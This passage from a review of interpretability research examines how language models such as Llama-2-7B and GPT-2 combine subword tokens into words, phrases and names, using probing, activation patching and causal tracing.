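For "dramatic", which Llama-2-7B receives as `dram` and `atic`, two of the five terms concern the word's own tokens: the loss of `atic` at `atic`, and the loss of `dram` at `atic`. The other three concern earlier tokens. With invented losses of 0.8 and 0.9 for the first two and 0.1 for each of the others, the score would be

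$$\frac{0.8 + 0.9 - 3 \times 0.1}{5} = 0.28.$$

In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the word's actual score was 0.582, the highest in the text. But no loss can exceed 1, so erasure of the word's own tokens can contribute at most 2/5, or 0.4. By the published formula, the rest must come from negative losses, which occur when tokens before the word become easier to read between layers 1 and 9. A high score can therefore reflect these gains as well as erasure.

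To extract a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues score every sequence in a document and accept sequences from highest score to lowest, skipping any that overlap with one already accepted. They keep the multi-token sequences that occur more than once. The 500 Wikipedia articles yielded about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 30.6% were multi-token words and 14.3% were named entities. The method found only 1.6% of the words in the articles and 1.6% of the entities. When they replaced layer 9 with any of the four other end layers they tried, it found at most 0.3%.

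For Llama-3-8B, the method produced about 900 sequences from the same articles, and only 5% were words or entities. Others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's implicit vocabulary consists of larger units because its larger token vocabulary already contains more whole words. They acknowledge that nobody has a list of the units a model uses, so an odd entry could be a true unit or a mistake. The extracted list is therefore weak evidence about which words a model has unified, even if the average effect at last tokens is real.

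#### Overwritten or recoded

The probes show only that a linear classifier can no longer find the tokens' identities in the vector, whereas the word "erasure" suggests that the model removes them. Feucht and colleagues checked whether the effect arose because the probes had seen the tokens in names less often during training. The sequences inside and outside the subjects were about equally common in the probes' training text, and the effect remained after the researchers removed the few that occurred often. These checks don't rule out that the vector at the last token still determines the earlier tokens but represents them differently. A non-linear probe, or one trained only on last tokens, would test this more directly.

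Patchscopes gives indirect evidence that information about the tokens changes form. The erasure begins in the early layers of Llama2-7B, yet vectors from layers 5 to 7 let the model write out every token of most multi-token words. In those cases, the vector must still contain enough information to determine the tokens. The model may have replaced separate traces of `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern` with a representation of "northeastern", from which its later layers can recover the tokens. This would be functional composition in van Gelder's sense.

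On this reading, erasure is evidence that the last token's vector represents a word as more than a list of tokens. But the two studies used different samples, so nobody knows whether the words with the strongest erasure are also the ones the model can repeat. If they were mostly words it can't repeat, the information would look lost.

### Adding up the pieces

*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) tests whether simple arithmetic on the vectors for a word's pieces approximates the vector for the whole word. It uses 3,432 English words that six models can receive either as one token ("limit") or as two ("li" and "mit"). The researchers ran each model separately on the whole word and on each piece, then added the vectors for the two pieces at each layer.

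The sum needn't equal the word's vector for the two to be systematically related. Peng and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation or reflection that best maps the sums onto the whole-word vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the sums and those of $Y$ are the whole-word vectors, they compute

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F .$$

They fitted $W^*$ on 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687. A sum counts as correct if, after the transformation, its nearest whole-word vector belongs to the right word. Addition worked better than multiplying the vectors entry by entry or taking their absolute difference, in every model and at every layer. How well it worked depended on the model and on whether the two pieces had been processed together:

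| Models | Pieces processed separately | Pieces processed together |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-expanse, Gemma 2 | Good match through all layers | Similar, but better |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Good match early, weaker in later layers | Better match, including in later layers |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate match at the embedding layer, little afterwards | Good match in the middle layers |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the five model families use three composition strategies. They found the same three patterns in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so the differences must arise in pre-training, and they suspect the training data. But a model that processes "li" and "mit" in separate runs cannot combine them, so the results for separate pieces show how the model arranges its vectors for words and fragments. That may have little to do with how it assembles a word in a sentence.

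The results for pieces processed together are more relevant. When "mit" can attend to "li", the sum of Llama's vectors for the two pieces matches the whole word well in the middle layers, whereas the sum for pieces processed separately hardly matches it after the embedding layer. This would be expected if the model assembles the word through attention. It doesn't show that the word is spread over both pieces, because the vector at "mit" is part of the sum and may represent "limit" on its own. Peng and colleagues did not test that vector separately.

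They also found that the summed vectors can hold information about a word even when they match the whole word badly. A classifier could tell from the sums whether a word was a root, such as "progress", or a derived or compound word, such as "hotpot". It scored above 80% in all six models, compared with about 56% for random guessing, and did well even in the layers of Llama where the match was poor. Word length was easier to predict from early and late layers than from the middle ones. This fits the idea that models turn spelling into something more abstract and recover the spelling later, when they have to produce text.

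### Whether the model relies on what can be read

These studies give good evidence that most English words can be read from their last token. They give less support to the stronger claim that the vector there is sufficient. Erasure occurs only at the last token, so later positions can still attend to the vector at `he`, from which `he` can still be read.

Yang and colleagues went beyond reading by removing the recovered words. For a token with output embedding $w$, they changed the vector $h$ at each of its characters to

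$$h - (h \cdot w)\,w,$$

from a chosen layer to the end of the network. (This removes exactly the part of $h$ that points along $w$ only if $w$ has length 1.) Accuracy on the question sets fell substantially when they started in the early layers, and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were readable early on, but removing them did great damage. Most of the others became readable only in later layers, where removing them made little difference.

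So the model uses information about the word's identity, at least when it reads text character by character. Yang and colleagues changed the vectors at all of the word's characters, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the last character's vector alone. The experiment also shows that some of what the logit lens can read from later layers has little effect on the answer.

Busigin and Pinter measured how closely the last-token vector of an artificially split word resembled the vector for the intact word near the end of Llama2-7B. The model's top next-token prediction was the same for both versions in 78% of cases among the fifth of words with the closest resemblance, compared with 24% among the fifth with the least. The model makes this prediction from the last token's own position, so the comparison doesn't test what later positions retrieve. It also leaves out naturally split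 words, which have no intact version.

The best evidence that a word's last token is enough to represent the whole word comes from a vocabulary-expansion experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, which replaced all the tokens of a word with one vector derived from its last token. After brief training to refine these vectors, Llama2-7B predicted the next token of Wikipedia text with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the original model. Later positions could not have attended to the separate tokens, because the input no longer contained them. The result covers only words that Patchscopes had already recovered, and the training may have added information that the original vectors lacked.

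A cleaner experiment than last-token pooling would keep every token of a naturally split word in place but, after layer 7, block later positions from attending to any of the word's tokens except the last. If the model could still spell the word and answer questions about it, the last token's vector would be sufficient from that layer on.

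## How the early layers assemble a word from its tokens

A word can be read at its last token only after attention has brought information about the earlier tokens there and the model has combined it with information about the last token. Researchers have traced both steps to particular components, mostly in the first few layers.

### Neurons that respond to whole words

The first evidence came from neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons in early layers that activate at the last token of a multi-token word. Kamoda and colleagues cite Elhage's example of "Libertarian", which the tokenizer split into `Libert` and `arian`. According to Feucht and colleagues, other neurons responded to the names of famous people, compound words and LaTeX commands.

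*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched Pythia, a family of open models, for neurons that are active on a compound but not when either of its words appears with a different partner. It tested 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and for each one found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a larger sample of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

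A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so a model can't reserve a neuron for each, and it is hard to avoid having neurons that respond to many pairs. Several neurons together can still identify one pair. Suppose three neurons each have an activity of 1 on "social security" and on a hundred other pairs, but no other pair activates more than one of the three. Their sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. The scheme suits words because only one pair of tokens can end at a given position, so the neurons never have to represent two pairs at once.

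When a word involves three neurons in this way, all three are active at its last token, so its representation isn't dispersed across positions. But recording the neurons' activity doesn't show how the information about "social" reached that token.

### Which tokens attract attention in GPT-2

Kamoda and colleagues answered part of that question from the weights of the smallest GPT-2, without giving the model any text. They analysed the first attention layer, where the vector at position $i$ is still the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. Multiplying out a head's attention score therefore separates the effect of the tokens from the effect of their places:

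$$
s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}.
$$

The matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, $b$ comes from a constant that the head adds to its queries, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides each vector.

The first term, $e_i W e_j^\top$, measures how strongly the current token attracts the head to an earlier token, regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues calculated this term between the second half of a split word and each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For `iens`, the top two tokens in head 7 were `_sap` and `Al`, in that order, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For `yo`, the top token was `Tok`, which completes "Tokyo". The same head connects `_Einstein` with `_Albert` and `_Korea` with `_North`, so it apparently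 treats the pieces of a word much like the words of a name.

They compared the layer's 12 heads by checking whether the token pairs each head scores highly are also frequent neighbours in a large collection of web text. They measured this with the AUROC, which is 1 if the scores rank all the frequent pairs above all the others and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Head 1 reached only 0.40 because it gives its highest scores to a second copy of the same token, which doesn't help to join `_sap` and `iens`.

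Of the two terms that depend only on position, one rises steadily towards the current position and the other oscillates. Their sum concentrates attention on the last few tokens. On real text, head 7 did attend mostly to its nearest neighbours. A head at `iens` therefore tends to attend to `_sap` both because the two tokens often occur together and because they are adjacent.

The AUROC does not measure word assembly alone, because a head that detects frequent token pairs such as "of the" would also raise it. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that a model should attend to preceding tokens selectively, since single-token words need no assembly, and that they have not found what switches this attention off. Attention scores also show only which tokens a head attends to. Researchers have to change the information the head collects to find out whether that information makes a difference.

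### Scoring how well the model assembles a word

Busigin and Pinter did this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, from which the earlier example of "poor" and "error" comes. They split words that normally are single tokens, which lets them compare the result with the model's own vector for the intact word. They call the similarity of the two vectors canonicity. In Llama2-7B, it is

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h_{\text{split}}^{(30)},\; h_{\text{intact}}^{(30)}\right),$$

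where both vectors come from the last token position in layer 30 of 32. They chose this layer because similarity there best predicts whether the split word and the intact word lead to the same continuations.

How well the model assembles a word depends heavily on where the split falls. The following words are among those with the largest differences.

| Word | Better split | Canonicity | Worse split | Canonicity |
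|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | `sh` + `own` | 0.96 | `show` + `n` | 0.29 |
| median | `med` + `ian` | 0.92 | `media` + `n` | 0.26 |
| gender | `g` + `ender` | 0.98 | `ge` + `nder` | 0.36 |
| cried | `c` + `ried` | 0.92 | `cr` + `ied` | 0.29 |

The model handles "shown" far better when it is split into `sh` and `own` than into `show` and `n`, the division a linguist would make. After `show` and `n`, the model's most likely continuation is `ights`, the same kind of error as with "advance" and "d".

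### Separating transmission from composition

Busigin and Pinter then paired a split that works with one that fails. In one condition, the two words share their last token, like `po` + `or` and `err` + `or`. In the other, they share their first token, like `fo` + `lder` and `fo` + `od`. For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed run. They then measured what share of the original gap between the failed run and the successful word this closed.

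For pairs with the same last token, the failed run starts with an average similarity of 0.44 to the successful word's intact vector, and the successful run has 0.91. Copying the output of attention in layer 1 raises the failed run to 0.69, so it closes

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%$$

of the gap. (Layer numbers in this kind of work usually start at 0, which would make this the second layer.)

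| Component copied in layer 1 | Token the two words share | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Last | 53% |
| Attention | First | 1% |
| MLP | First | 52% |

The design separates two jobs, and the first row of the table shows one of them, attention transmitting the identity of the first token. Both words in that row end in `or`, so only attention can bring the difference between them to the last position.

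When both words begin with `fo`, attention has the same token to transmit in each run, so copying its output changes little, as expected. The words differ in their last token, which is already at the position where the MLP operates. Copying the MLP's output now closes about half of the gap, which Busigin and Pinter interpret as composition, in which the MLP combines the signal from `fo` with the token at its own position.

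Attention may not produce exactly the same output in both runs of a pair, because the two last tokens produce different queries and a head could give `fo` more weight in one run than in the other. So Busigin and Pinter compared the attention outputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 within pairs that share a first token, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. In the three heads that carry the signal, it was between 0.83 and 1.00 within pairs and no more than 0.23 otherwise.

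The evidence for composition is a little weaker than the evidence for transmission. `lder` and `od` are different tokens, so the MLP would produce different outputs for them even if `fo` had no effect on its output. Some of the 52% could therefore come from processing the last token alone. To measure how much, one could copy the MLP's output from another word that ends in the same token but begins differently.

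Copying these outputs also changes what the model predicts. For pairs with the same last token, the failed run's most likely next token matched that of the successful word's intact version in 3.5% of cases. Copying the attention output raised this to 27.6%, while copying one from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. For the other pairs, copying the MLP output raised the match rate from 1.9% to 26.8%. Successful splits match in 60 to 64% of cases, so one component in one layer accounts for a large part of the difference but not all of it.

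Attention in layer 1 also reads the preceding token in ordinary text, so the patch might have worked equally well on any two tokens. Busigin and Pinter tried it on 1,000 sequences of two separate words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no intact version to compare with, so they measured similarity to the successful run. By this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for separate words. The layer evidently contributes much more when the tokens spell one word. Pairs like "the cat" don't show how the layer treats phrases with a meaning of their own, such as "black hole".

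### Longer words take more layers

To find out how many layers assembly takes, Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. If the stream after layer 2 already contains the information needed to represent the word, copying it should close most of the gap. They extended the pairs to words of up to six tokens that differ only in the first token, such as `ant` + `ic` + `ipa` + `tion` and `part` + `ic` + `ipa` + `tion`.

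For two-token words in Llama2-7B, copying the residual stream closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. Three-token words took five layers to reach the same level, but six-token words took only six. The number of tokens matters, and so does the distance from the distinguishing token to the end of the word. When three-token words differed in the middle token instead of the first, copying closed 80% of the gap by layer 3.

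The tokens in between help pass the information along. Busigin and Pinter tested this in the opposite direction, by replacing the vector at a middle position of a successful run with the corresponding vector from the failed run. Both runs have the same token at that position, so the two vectors can differ only in what attention has brought from earlier in the word. If the replacement reduces canonicity at the last token, the last token must have received some of its information from that position.

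In five-token words, each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it. This is consistent with information about `ant` moving through the word step by step. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In five-token words, the joint loss was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from replacing each position alone, so the other positions can partly compensate when only one is replaced.

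Even the joint replacement leaves most of the canonicity intact, so much of the first token's information must reach the last token directly or pass through the middle positions in a layer other than the one Busigin and Pinter changed. During assembly, several positions hold partial copies of the word's beginning, which don't all reach the last token at the same time.

### Predicting failures from layer 2

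If the model has largely assembled a two-token word by layer 2, a probe of that layer should be able to predict whether the assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter ranked split words by canonicity, took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and averaged each group's last-token vectors in layer 2. Their probe scores a new word by how far its vector lies along the line from the failure average to the success average.

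In Llama2-7B, this simple probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. A probe built from isolated words reached 0.91 on different words in sentences, but it did worse in deeper layers. Busigin and Pinter attribute this decline to information from the surrounding text, which gradually accumulates at the last token.

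The task is easier than it sounds because the experiment left out the middle 60% of words. The probe may also partly recognise final tokens that rarely end a word well. All splits of one word were kept together in either the training or the test set, but different words in the two sets can share a final token, such as `n`. A high score therefore shows that layer 2 contains a good predictor of failure, which may or may not be a trace of the assembly itself.

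### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention first transmitted the earlier token, and the MLP had its largest effect in the same layers or soon after. How many layers this took depended on how the model represents position. The table shows the layer by which copying the stream closed 80% of the gap.

| Position encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
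|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, GPT-J-6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo-1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

In Busigin and Pinter's summary, models with rotary encoding take one to five layers to assemble a word, and models with learned positions take five to ten. ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance, falls in between for short words but is as slow as the slowest GPT-2 model for four-token words.

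Differences in tokenizer, training corpus or model size fit the data less well than position encoding does. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but copying the stream after layer 1 closes 83% of the gap in GPT-J and 4% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is nearly five times as large as GPT-Neo, but Pythia-410M needs only three layers for a two-token word even though it is smaller than any of the models with learned positions. The comparison includes no two models that differ only in position encoding, so the strong correlation across the twelve models does not yet show that the encoding is the cause.

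Busigin and Pinter suggest that the difference depends on how directly a head can find the preceding token under each encoding, but they did not test this. Their explanation seems to conflict with the finding that the first layer of GPT-2 already favours tokens that are close and belong together. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this layer may capture the main mechanism of detokenization in the small GPT-2. In the two larger GPT-2 models, however, copying the stream after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. A head may attend to roughly the right place from the start, while the model needs several more layers to build a usable word from what it collects. The smallest GPT-2 could also work differently, as it was not among the twelve models.

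Yang and colleagues provide an independent test on newer models, using text split into single characters. They prevented characters that belong to the same normal token from attending to one another in the first five layers. This lowered the share of tokens that they could read from the vectors in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on all four sets of questions. In another experiment they blocked this attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Starting early reduced accuracy substantially, while starting late had a much smaller effect. (As they write the formula, the block also stops each character from attending to itself, so it may do some damage that has nothing to do with assembly.)

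All three models use rotary encoding, but they finish assembling words at different depths. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers, unlike Llama. The pattern was similar when Yang and colleagues split words at random into longer fragments. So position encoding can't be the only thing that determines how quickly a model assembles a word, although the two studies also measure different things. A vector may support the right continuation before the right word is its closest match in the vocabulary.

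### Early assembly is not instantaneous

A model can combine a word's tokens in one stage and recognise what they stand for in another. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found this division in Pythia-2.8B, using the names of 1,500 athletes whose sport the model could identify. From layer 2 onwards, they replaced the output of every attention head at the name with its average. The model became only slightly worse at identifying the sport, so nearly all the exchange of information between a name's tokens must happen in layers 0 and 1.

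At that point, a linear classifier could extract the name from the vector at the last token, but not yet the sport. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 added the sport in a form the classifier could extract. For two-token names, the team could replace the first stage with the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, with a modest loss of accuracy. The two vectors occupy different parts of the space, which distinguishes "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname. This resembles Smolensky's scheme, in which each element is labeled with its role.

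The name is therefore assembled at one position after two layers, but the model takes about five more layers to identify who it refers to. The layer at which a word is complete also varies with the word's length. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas could therefore be right that no specific layer integrates tokens, even if Llama2-7B finishes nearly all of its words within the first fifth of its layers.

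Busigin and Pinter tested only English words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole, so this conclusion may not extend to other languages or to words that are normally split. "Poor" rarely if ever appears as `po` and `or` in training, but the four tokens of "northeastern" appear together many times, and the model may assemble familiar sequences more easily or in a different way. Canonicity would also miss cases where the model represented a split word adequately but differently from the intact one. Measurements at the last token also don't show whether later positions still use the earlier ones.

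Within those limits, the depths in the table help explain some of the pooling results. In GPT-2 Large, 25% depth is layer 9 of 36. The model has mostly assembled two-token words by then, but three-token words take until layer 13 and four-token words until layer 15. A loss of accuracy from pooling at layer 9 may mean only that pooling interrupted the assembly of these longer words. In the smallest GPT-2, 25% depth is layer 3. If this model assembles words as slowly as the larger GPT-2 models, most of its multi-token words were still incomplete at that layer, which would explain why it lost far more accuracy on definitions under last-token pooling than under mean pooling.

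The same explanation probably doesn't apply to Llama3-8B, where 25% depth is layer 8. Llama2-7B has largely assembled even six-token words by layer 6, and Llama 3 uses the same kind of position encoding. If Llama3-8B assembles words at a similar pace, something else, such as the start-of-text token, must explain why it loses nearly all its accuracy on definitions under last-token pooling.

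## Phrases and named entities

Nearly all the evidence for early assembly comes from single words. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the early attention layer that was important for joining the pieces of a word did little for pairs such as "the cat". Phrases also pose a different problem, because their words already have meanings. A token like `ort` contributes no meaning of its own to "northeastern", so the model has to combine it with its neighbours to get one.

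Phrases vary in how much of their meaning comes from their individual words. Linguists call a phrase compositional if its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. "Red car" is compositional. "Kitchen chair" is only partly so, because the two words don't specify how the chair relates to kitchens. "Kick the bucket", in the sense of dying, is not compositional, and neither are many names.

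A model could keep "red" and "car" at their own positions and let later layers retrieve both when needed. That would not be enough for "kick the bucket", because the literal meanings of "kick" and "bucket" don't combine to mean "die". At some point the model has to recognise the whole expression. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for compounds such as "social security", which suggests that models recognise some compounds at the last token. The losses under phrase-level pooling are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because many of the pooled phrases were long.

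### Comparing phrase vectors with human judgements

Early studies compared models' vectors with people's judgements of meaning. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) tested five models of the BERT generation on 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1 ("average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, scored 0.724). They represented each phrase by a single vector, such as its last word's vector or the mean over both words, and checked at every layer whether pairs with higher human scores also had higher cosine similarity.

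The mean did well on the full set. But phrases that share a word tend to have similar meanings, and their averages will be similar even if the model doesn't combine the words. Yu and Ettinger repeated the test on 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same two words in opposite orders. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity score of 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.382. On these pairs the correlation often fell to about zero. It was somewhat higher when the phrases appeared in full sentences, but stayed below 0.3 in every model. Yu and Ettinger conclude that the vectors mostly reflect which words a phrase contains.

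This tests whether phrase meaning is readable, with cosine similarity as the reader. A failure could mean that the models have no representation of the phrase, or that they have one and cosine similarity misses it. Suppose the first entry of a vector represents the topic, the second represents the exact meaning, and the third represents something irrelevant, such as how usual the word order is:

| Phrase | Vector | Reversed phrase | Vector | Cosine |
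|---|---|---|---|---|
| law school | (10, 1, 0) | school law | (10, −1, 0) | 0.98 |
| adult female | (10, 1, 2) | female adult | (10, 1, −2) | 0.92 |

The second entry separates "law school" from "school law" but not "adult female" from "female adult", which matches how people understand these phrases. The cosines still rank the pairs in the wrong order, because the irrelevant third entry affects them more than the second does.

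Yu and Ettinger anticipated part of this objection. They trained a small classifier to recognise paraphrases, and it could in principle have learned to use whichever entries matter. When the phrases in every pair shared exactly half their words, its accuracy was at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

One of Yu and Ettinger's examples suggests that the classifier was too weak to settle the matter. It had to accept "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase of "communication infrastructure" and reject "data infrastructure". Word meanings alone are enough to do this, because "telecommunications" is closer to "communication" than "data" is. If the vectors represent words as faithfully as Yu and Ettinger believe, a classifier that could use this information should have scored well above 60%.

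A further test gave the opposite result, which is just as hard to interpret. It checked whether the models placed "horse ran" near "gallop" and "color ran" near "dissolve", and they mostly did. In BERT, the vector at "ran" did well by itself, so it must have included information from the preceding word. But "gallop" is close to "horse" whatever "ran" means, so the vector may only have encoded that the phrase is about a horse. Yu and Ettinger acknowledge that word associations could explain the result, and they had too few examples to control for them.

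### Predicting a phrase from its parts

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, asked how well the vector for a phrase can be predicted from the vectors for its two halves. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations, and split each one according to its syntax tree. They then extracted vectors from the last layer of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. For a phrase $x$ with parts $a$ and $b$, the formula that usually worked best was

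$$\hat r(x) = \alpha_1\, r(a) + \alpha_2\, r(b) + \beta ,$$

with the same two weights and the same constant $\beta$ for every phrase. In BERT the weights were 12 and 20, so the prediction for "green eggs and ham" is 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus the constant. (Only the ratio and the constant matter, since Liu and Neubig measured cosine similarity.) The right-hand part tended to count for more.

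The predictions were very close to the real vectors, but this alone is weak evidence, because the vectors in these models all point in roughly the same direction. So Liu and Neubig also compared each prediction with the vector of a random phrase, and the formula still did better than the alternatives in most cases.

If a model represents an idiom's special meaning, the formula should predict the idiom's representation less accurately than an ordinary phrase's. To test this, the study paired idioms such as "devil's advocate" with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "baker's town". Three people rated how far the meaning of each of about 1,000 phrases follows from its parts. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and how well the formula predicted each phrase's representation. "Single vector" means the vector of the special token at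 the start of the input for the first three models, and of the last token for GPT-2.

| Model | Single vector | Average of all vectors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| DeBERTa | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The models also did poorly at the simpler task of picking the idiom out of a matched pair. RoBERTa did best, at 60%, and GPT-2 reached 59% with its last token.

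The results for names were closer to what one would expect, with names harder to predict than other phrases in seven of the eight settings. Among pairs of proper nouns in RoBERTa, "Alexander Hamilton" was one of the least predictable and "Dr. Volgelstein" one of the most. This would make sense if the model represents Alexander Hamilton as a particular person but relies on the parts of the name for "Dr. Volgelstein".

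I would not read the weak correlations as evidence that phrases lack a unified representation, because the experiment doesn't test for one.

A single vector could represent "red car" completely and still be easy to predict from "red" and "car", while a vector that is hard to predict could contain the meaning of an idiom or just noise. Of the five senses of "unified", the study comes closest to testing the constituent-aligned one, since it splits phrases by grammar. But it doesn't compare these splits with ungrammatical ones, and the conversion to two-part trees produced some odd parts, such as "and ham".

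The choice of layer is a particular problem for GPT-2, the only one of the four models with a causal mask. By the last layer, the vector at "bucket" mostly serves to predict the next token. The last-layer vectors for "kick the bucket" and "the bucket" may therefore be similar because similar words can follow both phrases, even if a middle layer represented the idiom's meaning, dying.

*Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models* (2025) tests models against linguistic theory instead of ratings. Montague semantics treats the meaning of a phrase as the result of applying the meaning of one part to the meaning of another, so an adjective can work as a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of the phrase. The theory has to explain why a red car is both red and a car, while a fake gun is not a gun. The paper derives three tests of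 compositional behaviour from this tradition and finds that current models do not behave as the theory predicts.

It suggests that the models may be unable to capture these properties from limited context, or that the theory may be the wrong standard for systems that learn meaning from how words are distributed in text. Neither explanation implies that phrases have no representation. A model could have one vector for "fake gun" that later layers rely on entirely, and still wrongly infer that a fake gun is a gun. None of the five senses of "unified" requires agreement with a theory of meaning.

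An intervention would distinguish a model that doesn't represent an idiom's meaning from one that represents it in an unusual way. One could run a model on two stories ending in "kicked the bucket", one set in a hospital and the other in a farmyard, then copy the vector at "bucket" from the hospital run into the farmyard run. If the model then wrote about a funeral instead of spilled milk, the vector would carry the idiomatic meaning, regardless of how it compares with other vectors.

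The last token of an idiom also may not encode which meaning applies, because that can depend on later words. For example, "The farmer kicked the bucket" could continue with "and died" or with "over".

### Where models retrieve facts about a name

Names have been easier to study because researchers can ask a model for facts about them. Two studies of factual recall did much to establish the practice of using the last token's vector to represent a name.

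Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The method runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and saves the vectors at every position and layer. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved vector. The effect of that vector is

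$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

In a hypothetical example, if noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.6, the effect is 0.5. Meng and colleagues found large effects at the last token of the name in the middle layers, where the MLPs contributed most, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers, just before the model answers.

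Causal tracing comes close to testing whether a vector is sufficient. The researchers restore the vector at "Needle" while the one at "Space" is still noisy, so a recovery shows that later layers can get the city from "Needle". This applies only to the fact in the prompt, and if the recovery is partial, the other tokens may also contribute.

Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe a first stage called subject enrichment, in which the early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. For the Space Needle, these might include Seattle and towers. Information about the question reaches the end of the prompt separately, and attention heads there then extract the requested attribute. The Google DeepMind team's results on athletes fit this account, since the model they studied assembled the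 name first and added the sport over the next few layers.

If this is right, the last token's vector is readable and, for common facts, nearly sufficient. The model keeps adding attributes over many layers, though, so the representation is not strictly localised.

### What the last token of a name leaves out

Morand and colleagues challenge the assumption that the last token captures a name's full meaning. In their test, a trained input vector prompts the model to write out a name from a single internal vector. Their results for Phi-2 show that some successes do not depend on combining tokens.

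| Vector given to the model | Names reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the last token | 33% |
| Average of the embeddings of all tokens | 51% |
| Last token's vector from a middle layer | 64% |

A token's embedding contains nothing about the other tokens, so the model can guess a third of the names from their last token alone. About one name in eight is a single token, so some of these guesses are trivial. Combining tokens accounts for roughly the other 31 points.

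The average of the embeddings includes every token but not their order, and from it the model produced "YALIT" instead of "ITALY". The middle-layer vector does better even though it comes from a single position, so Morand and colleagues infer that it contains more than several tokens added together.

Whether the model can write out a name depends more on how often the name occurs in text than on how many tokens it has. For frequent names, the last token's vector is usually enough, much as if the name were in the vocabulary. For rarer names, the model has to copy some of the tokens from the text. Morand and colleagues could construct artificial vectors from which the model wrote out almost any name of reasonable length, so the size of the vector is not the obstacle.

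Some failures show what the vector does contain. From the vector for "Rangoon", the model wrote "Yangon", the city's newer name, so the vector identified the city but not its spelling. From the vector for "Roberto Mancini", it wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another figure from Italian football. This error is more than a harmless difference in wording, because the model recovered only the kind of person and not the individual.

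In a separate experiment, Morand and colleagues tested for facts instead of spelling. They fitted a linear map from the vectors of 50 landmarks to the vectors of their countries, using facts that the model knew. When they applied the map to the last-token vectors of other landmarks, the model wrote the right country in 74% of cases. They also tried averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens, and passing the vector through a trained linear layer meant to remove irrelevant information. Both methods made the results worse, although they had made names easier to write out.

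This largely reconciles Morand and colleagues' findings with the earlier studies. The last token seems to be the best single place to find facts about a name, but some of the information needed to spell it remains at the other tokens. Whether the vector is sufficient for a later layer therefore depends on whether that layer uses the facts or the spelling.

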